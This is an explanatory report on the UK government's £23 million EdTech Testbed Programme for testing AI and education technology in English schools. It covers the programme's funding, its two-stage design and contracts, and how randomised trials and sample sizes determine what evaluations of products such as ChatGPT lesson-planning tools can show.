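# The UK government's £23 million programme to test AI and education technology in schools

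## What was announced, and when

The EdTech Testbed Programme is a four-year government scheme for testing artificial intelligence (AI) and other education technology in schools and colleges in England. Bridget Phillipson, then Education Secretary, announced it on 21 January 2026 at Bett, an education technology show in London. In *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK Conference*, she promised "an additional £23 million" to expand an existing pilot into the new programme. The Department for Education (DfE) would recruit schools and colleges to try products in their classrooms, and would track how the products affected teachers and children.

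The DfE told the trade press that the programme would begin in September 2026 and involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *£23m expansion of school edtech and AI pilot*). In a procurement notice published on the day of the speech, the Department for Education (2026) said the programme would span the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30, so its funding would end in March 2030.

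Lucy Powell replaced Phillipson as Education Secretary on 20 July 2026, before the start date. The same reshuffle abolished the science department, which had been working with the DfE on a separate scheme for AI tutors (Times Higher Education, *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed*, 2026).

The £23 million was in the news again on 22 September 2026, in coverage of a survey that the government did not commission. The firm Public First had questioned more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in England that August. The results appeared in a report by the historian Anthony Seldon and the technology entrepreneur Tim Bunting, who want the government to move faster on AI in education. Sky News led its story with the finding that nearly half of the young people trust AI over a human to check a fact. Further down the story, which Black Country Radio republished as *Nearly half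 of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking*, Sky mentioned that the government had already announced £23 million for testing products in schools. The government had made that announcement eight months earlier, separately from the survey. The government spokesperson Sky quoted talked about the curriculum and announced no new money.

The DfE appears to have made no new statement about the programme in September, when it was due to start. Two days after the Sky story, Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reported the findings of a different DfE-funded scheme, the EdTech Evidence Board, a pilot that reviews the evidence companies hold about their own products.

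### The pilot behind the pledge

The Department for Education (DfE) uses "testbed" to mean a standing arrangement of schools, researchers and companies in which many separate studies of products can run. It sought schools for a pilot through its *Expression of Interest* (2025), which was open from 10 June to 1 September 2025. According to Schools Week's *Schools wanted to become edtech 'testbeds'*, the pilot was planned to last nine months and include up to 100 schools. Primary schools, secondary schools, special schools and further education colleges, which mostly teach students over 16, could apply. The products were meant to cut teachers' workload, improve pupils' results, or help schools include children with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND). The full programme kept these three aims.

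By January 2026, the DfE had received more than 280 expressions of interest from the edtech sector. Chantler-Hicks noted that it was less clear how many schools had taken part.

The pilot could not have finished before Phillipson spoke in January 2026. A nine-month pilot would have ended in March 2026 if it had started the day the call opened, and in June if it had started the day the call closed. *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025), a scoping report the Department for Education (DfE) published in December 2025, still treated the pilot's design as an open question. The Open Innovation Team did the research for the report. One of the DfE's stated objectives for the pilot was "testing the testbed", which meant finding out how best to run one.

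The government decided to expand the pilot before its results were complete, because it believed schools need this kind of evidence. The £23 million therefore does not show that the pilot worked. The timing is defensible, because lessons from a pilot can still shape a programme that is already funded.

### What edtech is, and who buys it

Edtech is short for education technology. The DfE uses the word broadly, for hardware, software and digital services, including AI tools, that people use for teaching, learning or running a school. Examples include maths practice apps, AI lesson planners, speech devices for children who cannot speak, and systems that record absences.

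The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the DfE's partner in the programme, defines edtech more narrowly. The EEF is an English charity that funds trials of teaching methods and products, and it will pay for the larger trials in the programme's second stage. Its *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* defines edtech as teaching programmes and approaches that use technology to support classroom teaching and learning. The lesson planner fits both definitions, but the absence system fits only the DfE's. Purely administrative products may therefore find it harder to reach the second stage, even though reducing workload is one of the programme's aims.

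The programme covers only England, although the UK government funds it. Education is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. The DfE's procurement notice lists only the nine English regions.

Schools and colleges in England decide for themselves what edtech to buy. The best evidence on how they do it comes from IFF Research's *Technology in schools survey 2024 to 2025*, a study for the DfE of mainstream primary and secondary schools. Between January and May 2025, the firm surveyed 795 school leaders, along with teachers and IT staff. Of the leaders, 56% said that decisions about investing in technology are made mainly at school level, and another 31% said that they are made partly by the school and partly by the body above it.

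Who makes the decision depends on the type of school. Among state schools under a local authority, the elected council of the area, 91% of primary leaders and 86% of secondary leaders said their school decides alone. Academies are state-funded schools outside council control, run by trusts that often have several schools. Most commonly, the academy and its trust decide together, but the trust mainly decides in roughly a quarter of primary academies and a fifth of secondary ones. A company selling a reading app in England therefore has to deal with thousands of separate buyers, from single headteachers to trusts buying for many schools.

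Only 35% of school leaders had any plan or mechanism for monitoring how effective their technology was, down from 41% two years earlier, and 22% had a formal evaluation plan. Over the following three years, 58% of leaders planned to invest in AI tools for teachers and 20% in AI tools for pupils.

### Why the government says testing is needed

The DfE's argument in the scoping report starts from schools' freedom to buy technology. The department says schools have little money to spare and many products to choose from, while companies have struggled to produce good evidence that schools can easily find and use. Products, especially AI products, change quickly, so a conventional research project may report on a version that no longer exists. Schools that feel pressure to adopt something new may then pay for a tool that does not help or does unintended harm. The DfE presents itself as the body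 best placed to bring schools, researchers and companies together to close this gap in evidence.

Three survey figures support the argument, and they carry different weights.

*EdTech, Ed (un)Tech, and Progs vs Trads*, a blog post by the teacher-polling app Teacher Tapp, reports that 87% of teachers want clear proof that edtech works, up from 79% in 2019. The post's chart dates the later figure to 2024. Hardly anyone would say they were happy to do without proof, and Teacher Tapp conceded that the point "may sound obvious". A more useful finding from the same post is that exactly half of teachers said they would be unlikely to trust the claims of the company selling a product. Independent testing could give those teachers evidence they are more likely to trust.

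The other two figures come from the IFF Research survey, where 91% of leaders said they consider the school budget before investing in technology, and 76% said they consider evidence of best practice. The scoping report treats budget as the "most influential" factor based on these figures. But the survey asked the 682 leaders who answered this question online which factors they considered, not how much each one counted. A headteacher who gave the evidence far more weight than the budget would still have ticked both.

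The full wording of the option was "evidence of best practice use of technology in schools", which would include a favourable report from a nearby school. The 76% therefore cannot show that three-quarters of leaders look for the kind of proof of effect the programme is meant to supply, and there are hints in the same survey that many do not. When IFF Research asked leaders which sources they use to choose products, 44% named their network, IT or business managers, 31% research bodies or academic journals, 29% other schools or user reviews, and only 3% government.

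That last number is awkward for a government programme meant to inform buyers, because a results page on a government website would reach very few of them if they keep their current habits. The EEF's involvement may help, since it is a research body and nearly a third of leaders already turn to such bodies. But IT managers look like the more important audience, and nothing in Phillipson's speech or the procurement notice covers how the findings would reach them.

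In the same survey, 86% of school leaders were also confident that their school had the expertise to buy the right technology. This doesn't defeat the DfE's case, because a buyer can know how to compare prices, check that a product runs on the school's laptops and negotiate a contract without knowing whether pupils will learn more. With so few schools monitoring what they have bought, those with misplaced confidence would also be slow to notice their mistake. On balance, the figures give fair support to the claim that independent evidence is missing, but much weaker support to the claim that schools will act on it once it exists.

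Phillipson described the programme's purpose more hopefully than the scoping report did. She expected the "cream of education tech and AI" to rise to the top, so that schools everywhere could benefit, and said in the same speech that AI could deliver the biggest leap forward for learning in centuries. Testing may well identify some products worth spreading. It may also show that many make no measurable difference, which is just as useful for a school on a tight budget to know.

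### How much money it is

The £23 million averages £5.75 million a year over four years. Divided equally among 1,000 schools and colleges, it would be £23,000 each for the whole period, but they will not receive all of it because the DfE also has to pay an outside organisation to run and evaluate the tests.

In April 2026 a government press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, listed the testing money alongside an additional £325 million for school connectivity up to 2029-30, about fourteen times as much. Improving internet connections in schools nationwide will always cost more than a research programme, but the ratio gives a sense of testing's place in the government's spending on school technology. The scoping report describes a Dutch national laboratory for AI in education, which builds prototypes as well as studying them, with a budget of €80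 million over ten years, or €8 million a year. The English programme's annual budget is smaller, but of the same order.

In January, Phillipson promised "an additional £23 million", meaning money on top of the pilot's existing funding. By the April release, the wording had changed to "up to £23 million", which allows the DfE to spend less. The release gave no reason for the change, which may be no more than cautious drafting. When the Department for Education (2026) updated its procurement notice on 9 February, it had just held its first meeting with possible suppliers and had not yet invited bids, so officials could not have known then what the work would cost.

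Most of the April release is about a separate AI tutoring scheme, under which up to eight companies would receive £300,000 each to develop tutoring tools for pupils in Years 9 and 10, roughly ages 13 to 15. The government aims to make the successful tools available nationally from 2027. Sky News mentioned the scheme and the £23 million in a single sentence in September, but the £23 million is for testing many kinds of edtech, whereas the tutoring scheme pays companies to build new AI tutors.

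## How the testing programme is organised

The EdTech Testbed Programme has two stages. In Stage 1, a research organisation contracted by the DfE will run up to 100 rapid evaluations, which are short studies of whether a product shows early signs of helping. In Stage 2, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) will run up to 15 larger studies of the most promising products, at a cost of £7 million. These will be robust evaluations, such as randomised controlled trials, in which participants are chosen at random to receive the product. The EEF will also advise on methods in Stage 1.

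To see how the stages fit together, suppose a small company sells an AI tool that marks science homework for 12-year-olds and drafts comments for their teacher to check. The founders believe it saves each teacher two hours a week, but their only evidence is a few grateful emails.

### Getting a place

The Department for Education does not appear to have published entry rules for the full programme, so the best guide is the call for applications it issued for the pilot in 2025. It invited companies of any size and wanted a separate application for each tool. A company had to describe the tool, explain why it wanted to take part and summarise any existing evidence. It also had to share "backend data" from the tool, such as records of who used it and when. If teachers report that a marking tool saved them no time, researchers can use these records to check whether the tool was ineffective or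 teachers hardly used it.

Schools and colleges applied separately. The Department for Education asked them what technology they already used and why they wanted to join. For taking part, they would get the products free, staff training and contact with other institutions in the pilot. Companies would get classroom feedback and evidence to help them improve their products, but the call listed no payment for them.

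Because companies volunteer, the programme is unlikely to test a representative sample of the products schools buy. A firm whose app is already in thousands of schools has little to gain from an independent test and could lose a lot, while the marking company risks almost nothing. The Open Innovation Team, which wrote the scoping report for the DfE, expected the choice of products to depend mainly on which tools were available and which companies were willing to take part. The DfE could correct for this by approaching the makers of widely used products.

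Some products may enter the programme by another route. According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, a project page about work by the DfE and i.AI, the government's AI unit, officials will measure the effect of new AI tutoring tools partly through the Testbed Programme. The government is paying companies to develop such tools, so it has a stake in the results, which makes it more important that outside researchers run the tests.

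### Stage 1: up to 100 short tests

Once the marking tool has a place, someone has to find schools for it, train the teachers, let them use it for some weeks and measure what changed. Chantler-Hicks reported a figure of 1,000 or more schools and colleges, which would be about ten for each product if they were spread evenly over 100 evaluations. The number could be lower if the 1,000 includes schools in the Stage 2 trials, which the DfE has not made clear, or higher if there are fewer than 100 evaluations or some schools test several products.

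The pilot allowed 6 to 12 weeks for testing. The Open Innovation Team thought this was long enough to see a change in teachers' workload, but that reliable evidence on pupils' attainment or the inclusion of children with SEND would be "extremely difficult" to collect in that time. If the programme's rapid evaluations are about as long, they will be most useful for measuring effects on teachers' time, although two of the programme's three aims concern pupils.

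Even time savings are hard to measure. Experts told the team that teachers need training and time to get used to an AI tool before it saves them as much time as it can. A study of a marking tool that ends in week six may therefore understate how much time the tool would save over a year, because teachers may still be learning to use it.

### Stage 2: up to 15 larger trials

If Stage 1 runs to its full 100 evaluations, at most 15% of the products can go on to Stage 2. The EEF has said it wants the most promising tools, but neither it nor the DfE appears to have published a threshold for selection. In 100 short studies, a few mediocre products will look good by chance, and some of those will be among the products chosen.

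The EEF's own record shows how far a good first result can fade. On its research agenda page, the Education Endowment Foundation lists three completed edtech programmes with results from both an efficacy trial, which tests a programme in favourable conditions, and a later effectiveness trial, which tests it in more ordinary ones. It reports the results as months of extra progress by pupils:

| Programme | Efficacy trial | Effectiveness trial |
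|---|---|---|
| Stop and Think (science and maths) | +2 months | +2 months |
| Abracadabra (reading) | +3 months | +2 months |
| Accelerated Reader (reading) | +3 months | 0 months |

These three programmes show why a school should hesitate to spend much on the basis of a rapid evaluation, which is a weaker test than any of these trials. Three programmes are too few to give a failure rate.

A company may also need to be able to supply a minimum number of schools. When the EEF funded edtech trials in 2023, it looked for established programmes that could already deliver to at least about 50 schools or other settings. If it keeps that condition, the marking company could do well in Stage 1 and still be too small for Stage 2.

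### How the results are to reach schools

The EEF's page lists disappointing results as well as good ones. Pupils in two reading programmes, for example, made a month less progress than the comparison group. Schools can therefore expect to see the Stage 2 results even if they are disappointing.

Stage 1 has no such precedent, and the DfE does not appear to have published a plan for releasing its results. This matters because, if all 100 evaluations go ahead, at least 85 products will never get beyond that stage. If companies could advertise a good rapid evaluation and keep a poor one private, schools would get too favourable a picture of edtech. The DfE could avoid this by publishing every evaluation in the same format. It could use Plan Technology for Your School, an online service it launched in 2025 to help schools decide what to buy, though few school leaders currently turn to government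 for such advice.

### Four ways to design a testbed

The two stages resemble two of the four testbed designs that the Open Innovation Team compared in the scoping report. The team took these designs from a 2019 review by the innovation foundation Nesta. The designs differ mainly in how finished a product has to be and how much evidence they can provide about its effect.

*Co-design* starts earliest. Teachers and pupils work with a company to identify a need and develop a prototype. This can show what teachers want and whether an idea suits a classroom. It shows little about whether the product would help elsewhere, because few people take part and they helped design the product they are judging.

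*Test and learn* is for products that are ready for a classroom but still changing. Schools try them for a short time, researchers combine figures with interviews or other feedback, and the company improves them. This produces evidence of promise, which may not meet the standard for a full impact evaluation. The team's example is iZone, a New York City schools project. A 2016 report on it found that the method worked well for rapid evaluation, but that a tool's success depended heavily on the setting and on how well the school introduced it.

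An *evidence hub* runs or collects formal studies, including randomised trials, of mature products and shares the findings. This approach gives the strongest evidence of a product's effect, but it is expensive, and an average result across many schools may not hold for a particular one.

In an *edtech network*, teachers, developers and policymakers exchange experience through webinars, working groups and conferences. This is a good way to spread practices and hear about promising products, but it involves no formal testing, so it cannot separate a product's effect from the enthusiasm of the people who recommend it.

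Stage 1 is close to test and learn, and Stage 2 is close to an evidence hub, for which the team's example is the EEF. Combining them is sensible because the team found that no single design could meet all the DfE's aims, and a cheap first test can save the cost of trialling a product that teachers will not use. The network is the weaker part of the plan. Schools in the pilot were promised contact with one another, but neither stage is built around it, even though many school leaders already rely on colleagues and other schools when they choose products.

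Two foreign testbeds in the scoping report show what England could have done differently. Leanlab Education, a non-profit in Kansas City, offers four kinds of study:

- Usability studies, in which researchers watch and interview users for three to four weeks.
- Feasibility studies, which put a tool in classrooms for four to eight weeks.
- Rapid-cycle evaluations, which last 8 to 12 weeks and let the developer change the product between rounds.
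- Co-design research and school pilots, for which schools can get grants.

The Agile Network includes more than 140 schools and 80,000 students. A usability study of the marking tool might show in three weeks that teachers cannot work out how to correct a wrong mark. The English plan has no separate step for usability studies, so a rapid evaluation could lose much of its time to problems that a cheaper study would have found.

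The National Education Lab AI (NOLAI), at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leans towards co-design. Each project starts with a need, and teachers, researchers and companies then build an AI prototype and try it in classrooms. NOLAI had 17 active projects at the time of the scoping report. It has €80 million for 2022 to 2032 and another €63 million to scale up prototypes. If both sums cover the same ten years, NOLAI has €14.3 million a year, roughly double the English programme's average of £5.75 million. But NOLAI's budget pays for inventing products as well as studying them, so the difference does not mean that England is spending too little on testing.

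### What is known about the pilot

The DfE committed more than £1 million to the pilot, and the call for applications ran from 10 July to 1 September 2025, according to the scoping report. The call covered all three aims, but the Open Innovation Team advised the DfE to begin with workload alone, starting with tools for marking and feedback. It gave this advice even though, in a 2025 DfE survey it cited, fewer teachers said they spent too much time on marking (38%) than on lesson planning (41%) or general administration (71%).

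The team had other reasons for its choice. In a 2023 EEF report, 81% of respondents rated feedback, marking and assessment a high or medium priority for cutting workload, second only to managing behaviour. The government had also already spent £2 million on 14 AI tools in this area. There was also less evidence on marking than on lesson planning, where an EEF trial had found that ChatGPT saved science teachers about 25 minutes a week. The most striking figure the team found for marking was a saving of 7.1 hours a week in Indian colleges, which the team warned might not apply in the UK.

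These are good reasons for a pilot, which needs a question it can answer quickly, but they would be weaker for a four-year programme, because a focus on marking leaves out the support and office staff who do much of a school's administration. The team recognised this and suggested that later studies could include these staff. It also warned that marking tools could misread pupils' answers or treat some groups of pupils unfairly, problems that a study would miss if it counted only the minutes saved.

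It is unclear whether the DfE followed the advice, and there is no public count of the schools or products that took part. The DfE does not appear to have published any results by December 2026. Officials may well have used what they learned when planning the larger programme, but nobody outside the department can check which parts of the pilot worked.

### Earlier attempts in England

The DfE has had testbeds before. In April 2019, when Damian Hinds was Education Secretary, the department and Nesta announced a £4.6 million programme to involve schools, teachers and pupils in evaluating edtech products. It was part of a national strategy that set ten challenges for technology in education, of which Nesta took on four. The partnership included the EdTech Innovation Testbed. In 2020 the DfE also had a testbed for assistive technology, the devices and software that help disabled people with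 everyday tasks. The new programme covers these products too.

The pandemic disrupted the Nesta partnership within a year of its launch. In a final update, Nesta thanked the schools and companies that had kept going in "uniquely difficult circumstances" and listed the partnership's aims as better products, more evidence on good practice and wider use of effective tools. The partnership ended in January. The year was almost certainly 2022, since the update mentions the "pingdemic", the wave of Covid app alerts in summer 2021.

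According to the Open Innovation Team, a testbed usually outlasts the studies it hosts. The partnership with Nesta lasted less than three years, and in 2025 the DfE was commissioning research on how to design a testbed. The new programme has five times as much money and a longer term, but its funding is also temporary. The DfE has not announced what will happen to the network of schools after March 2030.

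### The contracts and the sums

The DfE divided the work for outside researchers into two contracts, or lots. Lot 1 is a review of existing evidence on the effects of edtech, intended to examine the gaps and identify where new studies would be most useful. The DfE could use the findings to decide which kinds of product to test first. *Edtech Impact Pre-Testbed (Lot 1)_proj_10264*, an entry on Stotles, a commercial site that tracks public contracts, lists the supplier as the research institute RAND Europe and the contract's value as £104,990.

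Lot 2 is the main contract, for a "research and delivery supplier" to test products in schools and colleges. The EEF describes the organisation that will lead Stage 1 in almost the same words, so this is evidently the same job. Contracts Finder's *Project_10223* (2026), the official early notice, shows that the DfE planned to take bids only from companies on an approved government list of research suppliers, and offered to introduce suppliers who wanted to bid together. Joint bids make sense because the work requires both skill in evaluation and the ability to recruit and support hundreds of schools. Suppliers could comment on the invitation to tender at an online session on 5 February, according to the DfE.

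The DfE has since awarded Lot 2 for £14.2 million. BidSonar, an independent index of public contracts, lists the award among the department's contracts on its page *Smartphone Research Trial* (2026), with a publication date of 23 September 2026. The list does not include the winner's name, and the DfE does not appear to have announced it elsewhere.

The contract price is a better guide than the £23 million total to what each test can cost. If the DfE spent the full £23 million on 100 rapid evaluations, each would get £230,000. Under the Lot 2 contract, the average is £142,000, and some of that will go on running the programme as a whole. Stage 2 has £7 million for 15 trials, or about £467,000 each, which is more than three times the average for a rapid evaluation.

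It is unclear whether the EEF's £7 million is part of the DfE's £23 million. The DfE described the £23 million as its own investment, and the EEF has said that it "will invest" the £7 million, which suggests that the sums are separate and total £30 million. But neither organisation has publicly added them together, and the £8.8 million that the DfE has left after Lot 2 would be enough to cover the EEF's £7 million. If the EEF is using its own money, the DfE has not explained what the £8.8 million is for. It might pay for product licences, support for schools or the department's own costs.

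### Whether testing has begun

There is no public record of any school testing a product under the full programme by December 2026. The EEF dates the programme's launch to May 2026, and the DfE had promised a September start. But the notice of the Lot 2 award came out only on 23 September, about three weeks into the school year. The supplier may have started work before then, but it would still have had very little time to recruit schools and train teachers for that term.

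On 1 December, the EEF's research page listed no Testbed trial in progress. This is weak evidence that none had started, because the page was out of date and still described the DfE's choice of a partner as a future event. In any case, Stage 2 cannot begin until Stage 1 has produced some results.

The pilot allowed nine months for a cycle with 6 to 12 weeks of testing. On the same schedule, a first group of evaluations that began in late September 2026 would finish around June 2027. Large trials take longer. The EEF tested Reading Plus, an online reading programme, in the 2024-25 school year and planned to publish the report in September 2026, two years after that school year began. At that pace, a Stage 2 trial that started in September 2027 would report in September 2029, and one that started a year later would report in September 2030, six months after the DfE's funding ends. Trials that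 measure only teachers' time could be quicker. Among products meant to improve pupils' learning, only those that pass through Stage 1 in its first year are likely to have a full trial result before the programme ends.

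## How a trial shows whether a product works

Suppose a school tries the AI marking tool for a term, and its science teachers all say marking now takes less time. The tool may have saved them time, but they may also have set less homework that term or forgotten how long marking used to take. To measure the tool's effect, researchers have to estimate how long marking would have taken in the same weeks without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look for a close comparison.

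### The steps of a trial

Researchers first choose an outcome to measure. For the marking tool, it could be the minutes a teacher spends marking each week. They then need a comparison group of teachers who work without the tool over the same weeks. If mock exams double the marking in December, they double it for both groups, so the comparison stays fair.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have spent about the same time marking. If schools could choose their group, the keenest would probably pick the tool, and keen schools differ from others in many ways. A randomised controlled trial assigns schools to groups by chance instead. For example, a computer might pick 50 of 100 volunteer schools to use the tool, while the other 50 carry on as usual. Random assignment tends to spread enthusiasm, good leadership and everything else that could affect the result evenly across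 the groups, including things nobody has thought to measure.

Chance can still make the groups unequal, especially if they are small. Researchers therefore measure both groups before the trial starts, which gives them a baseline, and adjust the result if one group already spent longer on marking. They measure both groups again at the follow-up, and the difference that remains after this adjustment is their estimate of the tool's effect. They divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, to get an effect size, which puts minutes of marking and maths test scores on the same scale.

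Researchers can easily lose the benefit of random assignment. If they drop the teachers who received the tool but never opened it, they compare the most willing teachers in one group with all the teachers in the other. The groups also become less comparable if the busiest teachers in the tool group stop reporting their hours. The *Mathematical Reasoning statistical analysis plan*, for a large trial of a primary maths programme, has sections on missing data, compliance and baseline imbalance between the groups.

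Researchers who can pick the outcome after seeing the data will usually find something that improved, so a good trial has a protocol written in advance. Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026) has spaces for the sample size, the threshold for a statistically significant result and the method for adjusting for multiple comparisons. Researchers can change a protocol if they do so openly. The *Mastering Maths evaluation protocol* (2024), for a trial in further education, includes a dated list of revisions. In February 2026, for example, the researchers changed which record of students' earlier national test results they would use as the baseline.

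### What other designs can get wrong

A before-and-after study is the cheapest way to measure change, because it needs no comparison group. Researchers measure the outcome, introduce the product and measure again. This is nearly useless by itself for judging a product's effect on learning, since pupils know more at the end of a term than at the start whatever software they use. Workload also varies over the school year, so a study of the marking tool that began during mock exams and ended in a quiet week would show a large saving even if the tool did nothing. Schools may also join because things are unusually bad, and a department that volunteers in its worst month for marking will probably have a better month next, even without the tool.

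A matched comparison design has a comparison group, but it is not chosen at random. Every interested school gets the product, and researchers use official data to find similar schools that did not. In the scoping report for the Department for Education, the Open Innovation Team suggested matching on features such as size, location, local deprivation and the share of pupils eligible for free school meals. This is easier to organise than a randomised trial, and no volunteer has to go without the product. But schools that match on all of these features can still differ in other ways, such as how ambitious their head of science is or how many staff vacancies they have. If ambitious schools are more likely to volunteer, better results caused by their ambition will look like an effect of the product.

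Another limitation of the design is that the comparison schools are not taking part in the study, so researchers know only what official records contain. Those records include exam results and attendance, but the team noted that this rules out outcomes that researchers must collect through teacher surveys. A matched comparison could therefore test a reading app, but it would be of little use for the marking tool.

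Randomised trials can also go wrong. Teachers in the comparison group may use the product anyway, especially if it is a free chatbot, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. Schools may refuse to join if they might have to fill in surveys without getting the product. The Open Innovation Team's answer was to give comparison schools the product once data collection ends. A harder problem is that there is no placebo for a marking tool, so teachers know which group they are in, and those with the tool may report the time savings they expected. Since only volunteers take part, the result may not hold in schools that would not have signed up.

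The team described a lighter study, called a pilot evaluation, for products at an early stage. It typically involves about 25 schools or colleges, lasts about a term and has no comparison group. Researchers use interviews, surveys and usage data to find out whether schools can use the product as intended, what support they need and whether the product looks promising enough for a full trial. The team recommended setting criteria for success, such as a minimum level of use, in advance. Stage 1 of the Testbed Programme may well rely on such studies. If it does, a good result will be a reason to test a product further, but will not show that the product caused any improvement.

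### Measuring workload, learning and inclusion

The programme's three aims differ in how quickly a product could affect them and in how well researchers can measure the change.

The Open Innovation Team recommended measuring workload by asking teachers both how many hours they work in total and how long they spend on particular tasks. A marking tool might save an hour of marking but add an hour of lesson planning, because teachers no longer know which questions their pupils got wrong. Researchers would need both measures to see that the time had moved from one task to another. Something like this may already be happening. In a study that Kenney (2026) covered in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, half the teachers felt that AI had lightened their workload, but only one in three reported working shorter hours, and one in ten felt that AI had made their workload heavier.

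The team also wanted evaluators to check the quality of the work. For a marking tool, this means checking whether it marks correctly, which is easiest in subjects with right and wrong answers. A tool that saves no time might still be worth having if it lets teachers give more detailed feedback.

Attainment is in some ways easier to measure, because pupils already take tests. National exam results are the easiest to compare across schools, but only some year groups sit the exams, and a study may have to wait months for the results. The tests schools set during the year give quicker results, and using them adds little work, but they may differ between schools.

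Inclusion is the hardest of the three to measure. The team suggested asking pupils whether they feel included, connected to others and happy at school, and surveying parents and teachers. It also proposed attendance as an indirect measure, but attendance might not reflect many improvements in inclusion. For example, a speech device might let a child join in a class discussion for the first time without changing how often the child comes to school.

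These differences explain most of the team's view of what researchers can learn in 6 to 12 weeks. Teachers mark work every week, so a tool that speeds up marking can show an effect as soon as they know how to use it. Learning builds up slowly. If an app raised maths scores at an even rate by a total of 0.2 standard deviations over a 38-week school year, the gain after ten weeks would be only about 0.05, which is very hard to tell apart from chance.

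The team also had practical reasons for starting with one aim. If a study covered all three, teachers would have to learn more tools, fill in more surveys and give more tests, and some might stop cooperating. Most products target only one problem, so covering three aims would also mean recruiting more schools and training teachers on more products.

Marking and feedback also came first because many teachers wanted help with them. The team cited a 2025 Teacher Tapp survey in which 22% of primary and 27% of secondary teachers chose marking as the task they would most like to spend less time on. Teachers who want a problem solved are more likely to stay in a study about it.

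### How many schools a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect simply because it is too small. The important number is the smallest effect it has a good chance of detecting. When researchers assign whole schools in equal halves, this is approximately:

2.8 × √(4ρ/J + 4(1−ρ)/(Jn))

Here J is the number of schools, n is the number of pupils measured in each, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that is between schools. The answer is in standard deviations. The part under the square root measures how much the two groups' averages could differ by chance. Its first term comes from differences between schools and its second from differences between pupils in the same school. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

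If ρ is 0.15 and n is 50, then with 100 schools the first term is 0.006 and the second is 0.00068. The square root of their sum is about 0.082, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.23. An effect of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. With ten schools, both terms are ten times larger, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.72, enough to move the same pupil to the 76th percentile. Few products could do that in a year, let alone a term. The 0.72 is also an underestimate, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes a large number of schools. With ten, the multiplier should be about 3.2, which raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.83.

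Stage 1 evaluations could also have about ten schools each on average. Testing more pupils in the same ten schools would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number in each, the formula gives 0.69, because the first term does not shrink. Pupils in one school share teachers, a neighbourhood and a timetable, so the 500 pupils in this example provide only about as much information as 60 unrelated pupils.

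Researchers can improve on this in two ways. They can use pupils' earlier test scores as a baseline, which removes much of the pre-existing variation. If the baseline explains half the variation both between and within schools, the smallest effect the trial can detect falls by about 30%. They can also randomise within schools, so that only some pupils in each school get the product. Differences between schools then cancel out and the first term disappears, provided the product works about equally well in every school.

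| What researchers randomise | Schools | Smallest detectable effect | With a baseline that explains half the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole schools | 10 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Whole schools | 100 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Pupils within each school | 10 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

On these assumptions, ten schools that each split their pupils give as much information as 100 schools that do not. But pupils share logins and teachers swap tips, and if the product reaches the comparison group, the trial will understate its effect. Some products also work only when a whole class or department uses them, and randomising classes gives less precision than randomising pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in colleges, due to run from February to May 2027, that randomises subject departments rather than individual teachers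 or whole colleges. Each college will enter at least five departments, and those selected will receive a guide to using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Colleges will get £100 if the teachers with the guide do not share it during the trial.

Trials of attainment are large. One described by the National Institute of Teaching used 118 schools to detect an effect size of 0.2 in GCSE maths. Researchers could not link exam results to individual teachers, so they had to randomise whole schools. *Effectiveness trial of Mathematical Reasoning*, by Flemons, Smith and colleagues, sets out plans for the primary maths trial to include 240 schools and 6,168 pupils.

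The Open Innovation Team gave a rule of thumb of 50 to 70 schools or colleges in each group. It estimated that about £1 million would pay for a study with 100 to 200 of them, which is enough to test one product properly. The team thought a matched comparison could spread the same schools over several products, because official data can supply as many comparison schools as researchers need. But if only ten schools use a product, the smallest detectable effect without a baseline is still about 0.36, even with unlimited comparison schools, because ten schools are a small sample of what the product can do.

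### The ChatGPT trial

The EEF has published two randomised trials of AI tools for lesson preparation. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), an independent research organisation, evaluated both.

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier trial, which involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, when preparing lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). Teachers in the other schools agreed to avoid generative AI for those lessons. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, both groups recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary.

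The main result covers weeks six to ten, after teachers had time to learn the tool. Those in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, against 81.5 minutes in the comparison group, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. The choice of weeks is reasonable, but outsiders should be able to check that researchers made it in advance. ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists those weeks as the main outcome. However, the entry dates from late July 2024, when the trial was ending, so it cannot show on its own that the choice came before the diaries.

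To check quality, a panel of science teachers ranked a sample of lesson resources without knowing how their colleagues had made them. The panel found no difference between the groups. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, treated this finding with caution because teachers sent in fewer resources than the researchers had hoped for and chose which ones to send. Teachers would presumably have sent their better resources.

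The EEF gave the time saving a high security rating, its measure of how much confidence a result deserves. The trial is good evidence that these teachers saved time on these lessons, but it covers only about five hours of their teaching a week, and NFER did not test whether pupils learned more or less. It is also an early result on an old model. According to NFER's *ChatGPT for lesson planning summary*, the researchers asked teachers to use ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version.

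### The Aila trial

Aila is an AI lesson assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, which the teacher refines. When Oak launched Aila in 2024, it said research with about 60 teachers had found that the tool saved them around three and a half hours a week, as Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*.

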